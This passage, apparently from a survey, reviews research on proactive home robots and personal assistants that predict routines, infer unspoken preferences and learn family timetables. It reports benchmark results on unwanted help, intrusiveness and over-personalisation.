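| Method | Used objects moved to the right place | Used objects moved to the wrong place | Used objects left alone | Unused objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical locations only | 23.0% | 16.2% | 60.8% | 8.9% |
| FreMEn | 29.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% | 4.7% |
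| Graph neural network | 40.5% | 3.8% | 55.7% | 0.8% |

FreMEn relies heavily on the time of day, so if someone has breakfast early, it may put the bowl back in the cupboard while they are still eating. It also treats each object separately, whereas the graph neural network can learn that the milk usually comes out with the cereal. In a home with 100 unused objects, the graph neural network would move about one by mistake in each half-hour forecast, compared with about five for FreMEn.

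The new program still failed to help with more than half of the objects people used. Patel and Chernova believed that people would rather miss some help than have a robot move things unnecessarily, and they called for a user study. They demonstrated the system on a real robot that prepared and cleared a breakfast, but did not measure how people reacted.

### How SLaTe-PRO uses the day so far

The 2022 program used the time and the location of every object, but not what had happened earlier in the day. Patel, Prakash and Chernova added this history in a program called SLaTe-PRO, described in *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (2023).

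Every ten minutes, SLaTe-PRO receives the location of every object and, if available, a label for the person's activity, such as "having breakfast". One neural network condenses the latest object movements into a list of 16 numbers, and another turns the activity label into a second list of 16 numbers. The program averages the two lists. A transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences, takes all the day's averaged lists and the time, and predicts the next list. The program converts this prediction into likely object locations and a likely activity.

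The program can learn from the history that someone who had breakfast two hours ago probably won't have it again. The activity label can show that the person needs nothing, for example because they are leaving the house.

The researchers tested SLaTe-PRO on HOMER+, a revised dataset with three simulated households and 24 activities. In the original, each household did each activity only one way, so a person who had cereal for breakfast had it every time. HOMER+ adds one to three variations for 17 of the activities. The robot receives the same "breakfast" label whether the person is having cereal or oatmeal.

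They measured performance with an F1 score, which takes account of both unwanted and missed help. Suppose a robot puts out 20 objects, 12 of them wanted, and the person uses 22. Then 60% of what the robot put out was wanted (its precision), and it supplied 55% of what the person used (its recall). F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 12 / (20 + 22) = 0.57

If a robot fetches 20 objects and the person uses 22, the score SLaTe-PRO achieved means that 12 of the fetched objects are wanted, eight are in the way, and the person has to fetch ten more. The last column of the table shows how many of the 20 would be wanted at each score.

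| Method | F1 | Wanted objects out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 program | 0.43 | 9 |
| SLaTe-PRO without activity labels | 0.52 | 11 |
| SLaTe-PRO with activity labels | 0.57 | 12 |
| SLaTe-PRO with labels and questions | 0.60 | 12 or 13 |

A more recent result suggests that much of this performance comes from simple regularities. Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, tested a program that predicts what comes next only by counting what has usually followed the day's events so far. If it hasn't seen the whole sequence before, it uses a shorter one. It scored 0.72 on HOMER+, against 0.74 for SLaTe-PRO, and trained in about eight seconds instead of more than three hours. These scores combine activities and objects, so they are not comparable with the 0.57 above. Consulting the language model GPT-4.1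 when the counts were inconclusive raised the score only to 0.73. The test did not involve people, but the researchers plan a study that will.

### When the robot asks

Some behaviour is unpredictable. If a person chooses between cereal and oatmeal at random, for example, the robot can't predict the choice better than chance, however much it has observed. SLaTe-PRO can therefore ask questions such as "Will you be having dinner soon?" or "Will you have cereal for breakfast today?"

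It chooses a question by how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about which objects will move:

expected information gain = Σ p(answer) × (uncertainty now − uncertainty after that answer)

The program measures uncertainty as entropy. It calculates how much a question is expected to reduce that uncertainty, taking every possible answer into account, and asks its best question if the expected reduction is above 0.5. Suppose there is only one object to consider. If there is a 50% chance that the person will use the cereal, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and a truthful answer would remove all of it, so the robot asks. If the person uses the milk on 95% of mornings, the uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, which is below the threshold, so the robot brings the milk without asking.

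Questions helped most with irregular activities, which the researchers defined as those whose starting times had a standard deviation of more than an hour. F1 for the objects involved rose from 0.43 to 0.49. Every method scored 0.97 on one household's toothpaste, which the person used at nearly the same times every day, so questions could hardly improve those predictions.

SLaTe-PRO asked a question with about 18% of its predictions. At that rate, a robot that made a prediction every ten minutes from 6 a.m. to midnight would ask about 19 questions a day. The answers would help it get less than one extra object right for every 20 it put out. The simulated person also answered every question correctly, but a real person may not know at 6:30 a.m. what they want for breakfast at 8.

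Even a correct answer could mislead the program. If the answer was that the person would not be using the cereal, the program sometimes predicted oatmeal instead, because it had wrongly predicted breakfast with high confidence.

### Whether the person wants help

All of these scores rest on the assumption that people want a robot to fetch whatever they were about to fetch themselves. Patel and Chernova's 2022 paper cites three earlier studies as evidence that people strongly prefer a robot that helps without being asked. But *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that in one of those studies, by Baraglia and colleagues, most people said they would rather control when the robot helped, even though they worked best with one that helped whenever it could.

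Other studies also suggest that whether people want unrequested help depends on the situation. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), participants welcomed it from robotic furniture when their hands were full or during routine tasks such as taking medication. Otherwise they preferred to ask, and they often wanted the furniture to confirm with them before it moved. Some participants in *Towards Fluent Interaction with Cyber-Physical Architecture* (2026), a study of a robotic wall, preferred manual control because they worried that the wall would misinterpret them.

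Help can also come too soon. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) found strong interest in robots that offer help during a work task, but nine of the 20 participants worried about robots responding too quickly. One said that a worker with expertise would not like getting help "very soon". This may well apply at home too, since most people are experts at tasks like making their own breakfast.

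Patel and Chernova (2024) tried to learn these preferences directly in *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback*. Their system, TAACo, predicts whether a person would like the robot to do a task now, do it later, remind them about it or leave it alone. The researchers interviewed five older adults about 74 to 85 household tasks each. Agreement among the participants was only 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, so no single default would have suited them all.

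When asked about mixing the batter for a birthday cake, one participant was happy to trust the robot with a recipe, but another said, "I'm particular about cooking and such, I'd rather do it myself." Even perfect predictions of when each of them would bake would not show which one wanted help. Preferences could also change with the day. One participant was usually too busy to water the plants and wanted the robot to do it, but preferred a reminder at weekends.

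TAACo first has GPT-4 rate each task on general concepts, such as how mundane it is, how fragile the objects are and whether people tend to be particular about it. A smaller neural network then learns from one person's feedback which of these concepts matter to them. If someone tells the robot not to cook pasta because they are particular about food, the robot can infer that they probably want to cook their own omelette too.

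After 40 pieces of feedback, each about a single task, TAACo chose the right response for 71% of new tasks. This was 16% better than GPT-4 with the same feedback and 54% better than a system of explicit rules. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's ratings with the participants' own judgements where available, accuracy rose to 89%. A current language model would probably make fewer obvious mistakes than GPT-4, which rated a pot as involving an open flame, but it would still need feedback to learn whether a particular person cares who mixes the batter.

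Most of TAACo's errors were cautious, such as skipping a task the person wanted done. But in 9% of cases, it would have done something the person wanted to keep for themselves or had ruled out. At that rate, a robot that considered 20 tasks a day would make nearly two of these errors daily. The participants were real people, but they responded to described scenarios and had not lived with the robot.

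### A simulated person who reacts

The tests of SLaTe-PRO replayed a fixed record of each day. If the robot moved a bowl to the wrong shelf, it lost points, but before the next prediction the bowl was back where the person had left it. In a real home, the bowl would still be on the wrong shelf, and the person would have to look for it.

Patel and Chernova's 2026 paper, *Robots That Take Initiative*, tests what happens when mistakes persist. A simulated person follows the HOMER+ routines in all three households and skips any step the robot has already done. When the robot does something else, a language model determines the person's response. The programs retrain every five days on records that include the robot's actions.

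The table compares SLaTe-PRO with STREAK, a 2025 method designed to adapt as routines change, and GAP, the paper's new method. It also includes an ideal robot that knows what the person will do next. "Moves saved" is the number of moves the robot spares a person minus the number the person makes to undo the robot's work. "Moves disrupted" counts planned moves that became harder because the object was not where the person expected.

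| Method | F1 on a fixed record | F1 with a reacting person | Moves saved | Moves disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 0.63 | 0.22 | 2% | 18% |
| STREAK | 0.68 | 0.00 | −160% | 11% |
| GAP | Not reported | 0.39 | 18% | 12% |
| Ideal robot | Not reported | 0.62 | 44% | 8% |

SLaTe-PRO saved almost no work, and STREAK created far more than it saved, adding about 160 moves for every 100 the person would have made alone. A misplaced object creates an arrangement the program has not seen before, which leads to more mistakes, and the program then learns from records full of its own errors. Even the ideal robot saved fewer than half the moves, because people often move several things in quick succession and it could not act before they did.

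GAP first uses a language model to divide the record of object movements into named activities, such as "cereal or oatmeal breakfast". It learns the usual steps of each activity, estimates which one is under way and predicts the next. It also tracks how often the person builds on each kind of help instead of undoing it, and becomes less likely to repeat a move the person rejected earlier that day. GAP saved 31% of moves and had an F1 of 0.45 with a simpler simulated person, who followed a script without adapting to the robot.

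No real people took part in the test. A small language model from 2024, gpt-4o-mini, played the person, and the simulated person could not use the time the robot saved for new activities. In the paper's example, a busy person makes an omelette once the robot has taken over the toast. A real household would change in ways that the test doesn't capture, but the test is still much better evidence than a replayed record.

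The test also assumes that every move takes the same effort, although the paper's general theory allows the burden of an action to depend on how much someone enjoys it. Suppose a robot spares someone 18 moves. Sparing them 15 of these benefits them by 1 unit each, but the other three are part of something they value doing themselves, and losing each one harms them by 6 units. The net benefit is 15 × 1 − 3 × 6 = −3, so the person would have been better off without the robot, but the test would record 18 moves saved.

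This assumption also affects how sure the robot must be before it acts. GAP considers any move with at least 10% confidence, because that setting saved the most moves. That may be reasonable for a cereal bowl, which is easy to put back. But in the earlier example of the widow's cup, the assistant had to be more than 98% sure that the cup did not matter before clearing it away.

### A memory rewritten each night

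Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, tested their system on recordings of a real person. About once a second, a model that interprets images and text processes recent camera images and a written memory of the person's routine, then chooses a task or no action. A second model controls the robot arm. Each night, the first model reviews the day's video and revises the memory, without retraining.

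The memory divides the routine into phases, such as preparing breakfast, eating and working. Each phase has its own rules about when to help and its own events that lead to the next phase. The phases matter because the same scene can require different actions in different phases. With a plain list of rules, the system learned to bring milk when the person held a bowl, and kept proposing it after they had started eating. With phases, it recognised that the person was already eating and did nothing.

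The researchers filmed one person repeating the same breakfast and desk routine for about four minutes a day on five days. They took one picture per second, 1,146 in all, and labelled each one themselves with the type of help they considered appropriate. Over the five days, the system's average delay in offering help fell from about five seconds to one. The table gives its F1 score for each task and how often the arm completed the task in a separate test.

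| Task | F1 on day 1 | F1 on day 5 | Arm succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring cereal | 0.06 | 0.78 | 9 of 10 |
| Bring milk | 0.00 | 0.75 | 3 of 10 |
| Put cereal away | 0.00 | 0.19 | 8 of 10 |
| Put milk away | 0.07 | 0.52 | 5 of 10 |
| Put the bowl away | 0.27 | 0.60 | 8 of 10 |
| Throw away a used wipe | 0.82 | 0.69 | 8 of 10 |

The system also became more intrusive. It proposed a task in 10% of the moments when it should have done nothing on the first day, and in 26% on the fifth. It sometimes acted when the person had only briefly picked something up. Lee and colleagues say that asking the person would often be better in such cases, but their system has no way to ask.

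The system adapted quickly. When the researchers switched to a routine in which the person took vitamins instead of eating cereal, the old memory initially made the system worse at finding chances to help than having no memory. After one nightly revision, the memory worked about as well as one built from scratch for the new routine. SLaTe-PRO, by comparison, trained on 60 days of observations.

The nightly review treats anything the person did without help as a missed opportunity. If they put the cereal away themselves, it adds or broadens a rule so that the robot will do it next time. In the widow's kitchen, the same review might lead the robot to set out the second cup. The review can use feedback, but if the person gives none, the fact that they did something themselves counts as a reason for the robot to take over. That reasoning is plausible for dealing with a used wipe, but not for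 an act whose meaning depends on who performs it, such as sweeping the porch with the *Lakshmi jhadu*.

### Frequent acts and important ones

Prediction works best for actions that people repeat often, and these tests give frequent actions nearly all the weight. The sample days in *Robots That Take Initiative* contain between 62 and 68 object movements. At that rate, a birthday breakfast involving ten objects would make up about 0.04% of a year's movements, so a robot could mispredict all ten movements every year with almost no effect on its F1 score. HOMER could not include such a breakfast because the researchers asked the workers about a typical day.

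Choosing questions by information gain does not solve this. If a family uses a paper crown on one day in 365, the uncertainty about whether they will use it on any given day is only about 0.03 bits, so SLaTe-PRO would not ask. In the tests, it also skipped questions about sporadic activities. When one simulated person watched television at random times, the program stopped predicting this and only put the remote control away afterwards. That was sensible, since a better prediction would have helped little, but the program has no way to identify a rare event that matters a great deal.

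Gonzalez and colleagues also tested how well programs handle "noise", including objects that people move for reasons unrelated to their current activity. Ignoring these movements makes the predictions more stable. But a program that handles noise well might also ignore a photograph that someone takes down from the shelf each year on an anniversary, just as it would ignore a cup that the dog has pushed across the room.

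Patel and colleagues describe what SLaTe-PRO does when a day departs from the usual pattern. It ignores unfamiliar objects in a new activity, so it would probably leave the paper crown alone. But if someone has breakfast in bed, it treats the bowl as misplaced and tries to take it back to the table. If someone repots plants in kitchen bowls, it tries to put the bowls away. When a person is ill or on holiday, it still brings out the usual things and then clears them up. A robot with this fault could keep setting out a husband's cup after he had died.

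A separate check on whether help is welcome would prevent some of these mistakes. Patel and Chernova designed TAACo so that it could filter tasks another program proposes, but GAP does not include it. TAACo learns from what people say about similar tasks, so it can infer that someone wants to bake a birthday cake alone without observing this every week. The answers to its questions also stay useful longer, because a person may need to say only once that they would rather do a task themselves, whereas a robot might have to ask every morning whether they will have cereal.

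TAACo can still miss a preference that none of the feedback covers. One participant did not want the robot to handle their pet, but the 40 pieces of feedback did not always include a task involving the pet. When they did not, TAACo could not learn this preference, and the participant would have had to think to tell the robot beforehand.

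## Learning an unspoken preference from three demonstrations

SLaTe-PRO trained on 60 days of a household's object movements. A guest helping in someone else's kitchen may notice after only a few visits that the fruit always goes in the fridge. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether AI models can learn as quickly. Each model received three recordings of a simulated person's behaviour, then a vague instruction in a new scene.

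### Fruit on the bed

Their benchmark, Preference-based Planning, contains 290 preferences at three levels.

| Level | Preferences | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| How to do one action | 75 | Fill the cup halfway; slice the fruit thinly |
| Where things go | 135 | Keep fruit in the fridge; put toys in a box |
| What order to do things in | 80 | Wash before cooking; relax last |

The main experiments use only preferences about placement and order, because a model could satisfy many of the preferences about single actions by copying the demonstrations. Each of the 5,000 test groups has three demonstrations from different tasks and rooms. The demonstrations are unlabeled and each may contain several habits, so the model has to work out which one matters for the new instruction.

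In one case, the simulated person prefers to put fruit on the bed, which hardly anyone would guess without the demonstrations. In the first demonstration, the person puts an orange and an apple on the bed and a DVD on a table. In the second, a banana and an orange go on the bed and a club sandwich goes on the countertop. In the third, a strawberry goes on the bed, a pen on a table and a textbook on a bookshelf. The model is then given a grape, a pencil and a banana. GPT-4.1 put the grape and the banana on the bed and left the pencil alone. Llama 3, a smaller model, put all three on the bed.

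A rule-based program generated the demonstrations, so the simulated people follow their preferences far more reliably than real people do. They never forget, and nobody else in the home wants something different.

### Counting corrections to a plan

Xu and colleagues score each plan by its edit distance, the smallest number of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the correct plan. Suppose the correct plan is to wash an apple, cut it and put it on the table. A plan that leaves out the washing has an edit distance of 1. A plan that cuts the apple before washing it has an edit distance of 2, even though it contains all the right actions. When objects are interchangeable, the order in which the model handles them doesn't affect the score, unless the preference is about order.

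Edit distance does not measure how much a mistake matters. If the correct plan in the fruit example moves only the fruit, GPT-4.1 made no errors and Llama 3 added four unnecessary actions. But Xu and colleagues also say the pencil should ideally go on the table, like the pen. Then Llama 3 needs only two corrections, because it picked up the pencil but took it to the wrong place, while GPT-4.1 needs four because it never touched the pencil. A robot can therefore score worse for leaving something alone than for moving it to the wrong place, even though leaving it alone is much safer if it might be a keepsake.

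### Inferring a preference and acting on it

To find out where the errors came from, Xu and colleagues compared three conditions. The model planned directly from the demonstrations, wrote out its inferred preference and then planned, or received the correct preference before planning. GPT-5.5 received text descriptions of the scenes and actions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro received images from the videos.

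| Average edit distance | GPT-5.5, placement | GPT-5.5, order | Gemini 3.1 Pro, placement | Gemini 3.1 Pro, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans directly from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 | 8.72 | 24.51 |
| States the inferred preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 | 4.28 | 12.57 |
| Receives the correct preference | 0.14 | 9.77 | 0.16 | 10.24 |

The correct plans averaged about 16 actions for placement and 36 for order. When GPT-5.5 received the correct placement preference, its plans needed about one correction in every seven attempts, so it had little trouble with planning. Like the other language models, it also did what the instruction literally asked, such as handling the right object, more than 95% of the time. Most placement errors came from failing to infer or apply the person's preference.

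Preferences about order remained difficult to follow even when the model had the correct preference. The plans for these preferences are longer, and an ordering mistake can affect many actions. If a model does two eight-action tasks in the wrong order, its plan may need 16 corrections.

Stating the preference helped partly because it prompted the model to infer what the person preferred. The instructions for planning directly did not mention preferences. When Xu and colleagues told Gemini to infer the preference without writing it down, its placement error fell from 8.72 to 4.56, nearly as low as when it wrote the preference down. Writing it down made more difference for order, where inferring the preference silently reduced the error only from 24.51 to 15.73.

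Another part of the improvement may have come from extra information. The prompt that asks a model to state the preference lists every possible preference and tells it to choose one, while the prompt for planning directly has no such list. Choosing "put fruit on the bed" from a list is easier than thinking of it. No family could give an assistant a complete list of its unspoken routines, so a model would probably do worse in a real home.

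Stating a preference helps only if the model can use it to plan. EILEV, a small model designed to learn from first-person video, had almost the same placement error whether it planned directly (12.88) or stated a preference first (12.89). Giving it the correct preference reduced the error only to 11.18.

### Why order matters for rituals

Xu and colleagues also measured how often the models named the right preference, and repeated the test without the demonstrations to see how often the models could guess it.

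| Correct preferences | GPT-5.5, with demonstrations | GPT-5.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with demonstrations | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | 92% | 82% | 63% | 32% |
| Order | 78% | 19% | 52% | 14% |
| Overall | 85% | 50% | 58% | 23% |

GPT-5.5 could guess most of the placement preferences because many people put things in similar places, which makes its 92% score less impressive. If the demonstrations never turned a right answer into a wrong one, they corrected only about 58% of the placements the model could not guess. Unusual habits, such as leaving one chipped cup on the counter, belong in this harder group.

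Common sense was little help with order, which is a problem for learning rituals because many consist of ordinary actions in a particular order. A family may say a blessing before the first bite, wait for the eldest person to sit down, or turn off the lights before bringing in the birthday cake. An assistant can't tell the order from looking at the room afterward, so it has to observe the sequence or have somebody explain it. Encouragingly, GPT-5.5 identified the right order in about four out of five cases with three demonstrations.

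The benchmark's sequences are mostly practical, such as cooking food before eating it and cleaning up afterwards, and they concern the order of one person's actions. Family routines often involve several people. A model that learned "serve the soup, then the rice" could still serve the grandchildren first in a family that expects their grandmother to be served before them.

Short actions are easy to miss as well. After demonstrations of a person washing fruit before cutting it, Gemini often skipped the washing when it planned directly. It was much more likely to include the washing if it first wrote that the person goes to the sink before using the knife. Gemini received one image per second of video, which is enough to show someone at a sink, but a three-second blessing that moves no objects would be harder to detect.

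### Real videos and unfamiliar rooms

GPT-5.5 received written descriptions of exactly what the person did, which no camera in a home can provide. Gemini's overall accuracy of 58% is therefore a better guide to what a household robot could have learned from video with the models in this study. The two scores come from different models, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of video alone. But the other video models scored lower than Gemini, and Xu and colleagues identify inferring a preference from images as the main obstacle.

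The video models also seem to have relied partly on details of the room. Gemini identified 68% of the preferences about order when the test took place in the same room as the demonstrations, with the same objects, but only 52% in a different room. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%. Accuracy on placement fell by only about three percentage points for both models. The video models succeeded on largely different test cases in the two settings, which suggests that some of their successes depended on the background or the position of the furniture. This matters when a family moves house, because it keeps its rituals and would not want to teach them to the assistant again.

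More demonstrations generally helped, though each additional one helped less. EILEV sometimes did worse with five demonstrations than with three, apparently because the additional images distracted it.

All of these homes were simulated. *WatchAct* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used videos of real people moving objects around a table. A model might have to put everything back where it came from, or finish a task that the person had left incomplete. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a correct plan 37% of the time, compared with 97% for four people who watched the same videos. When a separate program carried out Gemini's plans on a real robot arm, only 14% of attempts succeeded. The people in the videos followed a filming guide, and the tasks concerned what had just happened rather than lasting preferences, so the results are not directly comparable with those of Xu and colleagues. Still,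 they suggest that the difficulty with video is not limited to simulations.

Newer models would probably improve on some of these scores. In the same benchmark, GPT-5.2 identified 82% of preferences from written descriptions, slightly fewer than GPT-5.5. Scores on video improved faster, from 43% for the older GPT-4V to 58% for Gemini.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) is a related test of a newer generation of models, set on a phone instead of in a home. Each model received a record of 3,051 past events in an invented user's life, followed by requests such as booking "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow. The restaurant is in the record, but the model has to ask about the time and the number of people. Claude Opus 5, the best of seven models, carried out 92% of the required operations but got everything right in only 48% of tasks. It chose correctly in 76% of the decisions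 it could base on the record and 51% of those where it needed to ask.

### Writing a rule down and saying it aloud

When a model in Xu and colleagues' study writes out a preference, it uses the sentence for its own planning and doesn't share it with the simulated household. The paper explicitly distinguishes this from communication. An assistant could write "fruit goes on the bed" every evening without telling anyone.

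Such notes would be useful to a family even if the assistant didn't mention them. Someone who wondered why there was a banana on the bed could look up the rule and correct it, which would be much harder if the preference were stored only as numbers inside a neural network.

Reading each rule aloud is riskier. Tolmie and colleagues warned that drawing attention to a routine could disrupt it, and Slovic's work suggests that people may form a preference only when asked about it. An assistant that announced "I have noticed that you wait for your mother to sit down first" might make everyone at the table self-conscious. The assistant could instead keep a note of the rule where the family can find it, and raise the subject only before doing something hard to undo.

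An assistant can also fail by asking too little. In Ning and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 requested only 44% of the information that only the user could provide. When the researchers added a stage for asking questions, models completed more tasks but also asked more unnecessary questions. Once a model has written down a plausible rule, it may well stop considering whether to ask.

A written rule also leaves things out. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a rule without details about the room is easier to apply in another room. But in a ritual, the details may be what people care about. From the widow's breakfasts, a model might reasonably write "set out two cups", which leaves out that one of the cups was her husband's. A robot could then follow the rule perfectly with any two cups from the cupboard.

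### Finding the right memory

Xu and colleagues gave each model the relevant demonstrations, but an assistant in a real home would have to find them among months of records and then use them. Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* with a simulated robot that learned about its user from explanations.

In the first stage of the MEMENTO test, the user gives a full instruction and explains its personal meaning. For example, the user tells the robot to bring a cup and a dish from the kitchen table to the living room, and explains that this is their dinner setup. Later the user asks only for the dinner setup. The robot receives five memories, one of which always contains the answer, and some tasks require it to combine two memories.

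| Tasks completed | Full instruction | Needs one memory | Needs two memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 85% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 64% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90% | 67% | 8% |

GPT-4o had an advantage, because the researchers removed tasks that it had failed five times in a row. These models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The tasks were reasonable, since four students with the same five memories completed all 20 that they attempted.

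The models were good at remembering what an object meant to someone, such as which mug was for coffee. They had much more trouble with routines involving several objects and places, and often relied on common sense instead. One user liked toys on a bench at playtime, but the robot put them on a table in the television room. Another asked for help setting up a candle for a cosy evening. The robot should have put the candle on a chair and then on a table, but it skipped the chair and failed the task. If the chair is part of a family's ritual, a robot that skips it has not done what the family asked, even if the step seems pointless to someone else.

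The robots were less successful when they had more memories, even though the memory they needed was always included. When the researchers asked GPT-4o only which personal knowledge a task required, it answered correctly 96% of the time with 20 memories, but it could still fail to plan accordingly. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and found that many could also recall a preference accurately but did not act on it. Preferences about health and emotions were especially difficult.

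Kwon, Choi and colleagues organised the memories by adding a profile that links each user to named routines, and each routine to its objects, places and steps, including the order of the steps. The profile substantially improved the results, particularly for routines. If someone wants to add a mug to their morning routine, the robot can update that entry instead of reconciling several old records.

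People also change their habits without announcing it. Lee, Park and Lee (2026), in *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions*, tested robots that had to find the object a user meant. One user's "trip to-go" was a backpack, another's was a pair of headphones and a third's was a book. In some tests, the user's routine had changed or a different object had taken the old one's role. Their system, POLAR, stores short, dated statements about each object, so it can prioritize recent ones.

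With GPT-5 planning the robot's route, POLAR found the right object in 14% of these tests. The success rate was 8% when GPT-5 instead received 15 unedited past interactions, including the relevant one, and 5% when it received no history. Where the habit had not changed and a single past interaction was enough, the success rate was 24% with either POLAR or the unedited records. The robot had to walk to within two metres of the object, so poor navigation probably caused some of the failures. Even so, POLAR's advantage from organising the records was modest, and with GPT-4o-mini it disappeared in the tests of changing habits.

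### Preferences applied where they do not belong

The second stage of MEMENTO does not penalise a robot for using its memories too often, because every request requires one. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this fault, which other researchers call over-personalisation, in *BenchPreS*. They gave language models the preferences of ten invented users, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and asked for messages to people like loan officers and lawyers. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message.

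| Model | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied | Unsuitable preferences applied after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

One model opened a loan application with a joke, and another signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo". Every model could recall all the preferences when asked, so forgetting did not cause these errors. When the researchers turned on explicit reasoning in two of the models, those models applied more preferences of both kinds, suitable and unsuitable, so a lack of reasoning was not the cause either. When told to use only suitable preferences, the models used far fewer unsuitable ones, as the last column shows, and almost as many suitable ones.

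The remaining errors would still be a problem for rituals, because most occasions don't suit a given ritual. If a remembered practice suited 10 evenings out of 100, an assistant with GPT-5.2's error rates after the warning would apply it on about 9 of those 10 evenings and about 19 of the other 90. Roughly two-thirds of its attempts would be mistakes.

People are much better than language models at ignoring irrelevant preferences. In a test from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), people correctly ignored them 86% of the time, while four language models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant remembers that someone likes music with a strong rhythm and recommends such music when they want help falling asleep.

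More elaborate memory may make this worse. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with and without several kinds of memory. Adding memory lowered their scores for avoiding over-personalisation by 26% to 61%, and systems that built detailed profiles of users tended to do worse than systems that just looked up past conversations. Kwon, Choi and colleagues' profile helped their robot carry out routines, but their test could not detect whether the profile also made the robot do so at the wrong time.

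An assistant may be unable to tell from three demonstrations when a preference applies. Suppose it watches three Sunday lunches at which everyone waits for the grandmother to start eating. The rules "wait for the grandmother" and "wait for the grandmother on Sundays" would both fit what it saw. To tell them apart, it would have to watch the family eat on another day, such as a Tuesday, when the children may eat as soon as they get home from football.

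## Family timetables: learned from location data or told to a robot

A family could reduce how much an assistant has to observe by telling it, for example, that the children have football on Tuesdays, but families are often unsure of their own timetables. Davidoff, Zimmerman and Dey (2010), in *How routine learners can support family coordination*, interviewed six families every night for six months about how they made and carried out plans. Only about 40% of events went according to routine. When an event deviated, people often needed accurate information about the routine and could not get it.

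No single person in a family knows the whole timetable. Suppose a mother collects the children from ballet every week and one day gets stuck at work. The father, who has never had a reason to learn the routine, now has to know when the class ends, which entrance to use and whether anyone else's child needs a lift.

About 90% of the content of these families' calendars concerned deviations from routine, since people write down a dentist's appointment but not the school run they do every morning. An assistant that read only the calendar would therefore learn almost nothing about the routine itself.

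### Why families don't program their homes

Smart-home researchers had often treated this as a programming problem and tried to make it easier for people to tell their devices what to do. In *Principles of Smart Home Control* (2006), Davidoff and colleagues argued from fieldwork with dual-income families that this approach misjudged what families wanted, which was more control of their lives rather than of their devices.

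Programs also need step-by-step procedures, but people think of chores as activities. A parent who plans to "make dinner" has not decided on the steps, which depend on who is home, what is in the fridge and whether somebody has to leave for swimming at half past six. Even a parent who enjoyed programming would have to start again every new school term.

In *Routine as resource for the design of learning systems*, Davidoff (2010) applied the same reasoning to children's activities. Families mostly coordinate these activities well, but the coordination still breaks down regularly. Families rarely document their routines, find them hard to express in detail and keep changing them, so describing them to a computer by hand is a burden. Davidoff proposed that software learn the routines instead, from a single lightweight sensor and without anyone labelling the data.

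### Learning who collects the children

In 2011 Davidoff and colleagues published a model that used location data from mobile phones to detect pick-ups and drop-offs, predict which parent would do the next one, and infer whether a child was going to be left behind at an activity. One of the colleagues, Brian Ziebart, had helped found maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the approach from which RLSP takes its model of Alice. He had earlier used it to learn taxi drivers' preferred routes from 100,000 miles of GPS records.

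Location data suit this problem because pick-ups and drop-offs follow recognisable patterns. At a pick-up, a parent travels to the child and the two leave together. At a drop-off, they arrive together and the parent leaves alone. After some weeks, a program can count how often each parent collects the child from each activity.

Counting gives only the usual pattern, and families need help mainly when that pattern fails. In 2010, Davidoff therefore proposed a Bayesian network, a model that combines what usually happens with evidence about today. Suppose a child's football ends at five on Tuesdays. The mother collects the child 78% of the time, the father 20%, and the other 2% of the time each parent thinks the other is going. Today, at twenty to five, both parents' phones are still at their workplaces.

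| Who is collecting | Usual chance | Chance that the mother is still at work | Chance that the father is still at work | Chance given both phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 78% | 5% | 95% | 46% |
| Father | 20% | 90% | 15% | 33% |
| Nobody | 2% | 90% | 95% | 21% |

The program calculates the last column by multiplying the three chances in each row and dividing the result by the sum of these products across all rows. The mother is still the most likely driver, but the chance that nobody is coming has risen tenfold. If leaving a child outside a sports hall is as bad as sending 20 needless messages, messaging both parents is worthwhile whenever the chance that nobody is coming is above about 5%.

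This calculation doesn't require a theory of what the parents value, because hardly any parent wants to leave a child waiting in the dark. The program can help regardless of why the mother does most of the driving. She may enjoy the conversation in the car, or she may have asked the father to share the job and given up. The location data from their phones would be much the same in either case.

Davidoff also meant the learned routine to inform the family. The father who had never done the ballet run could look up when it normally ends. This is a modest use of an inferred routine, because a wrong entry might make him early, but no machine would act on it, and the mother could correct it.

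Later research has tried to learn more of the reasoning behind people's movements. In *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior*, Banovic, Buzali and colleagues describe routines as links between situations and the actions they trigger. They used an existing algorithm for predicting activities to model these links in two datasets. The resulting routines predicted people's actions and agreed with earlier research. In *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks to sequences of daily activities and trips. Researchers who model travel demand have turned to modelling activities because people mostly travel to do something at their destination.

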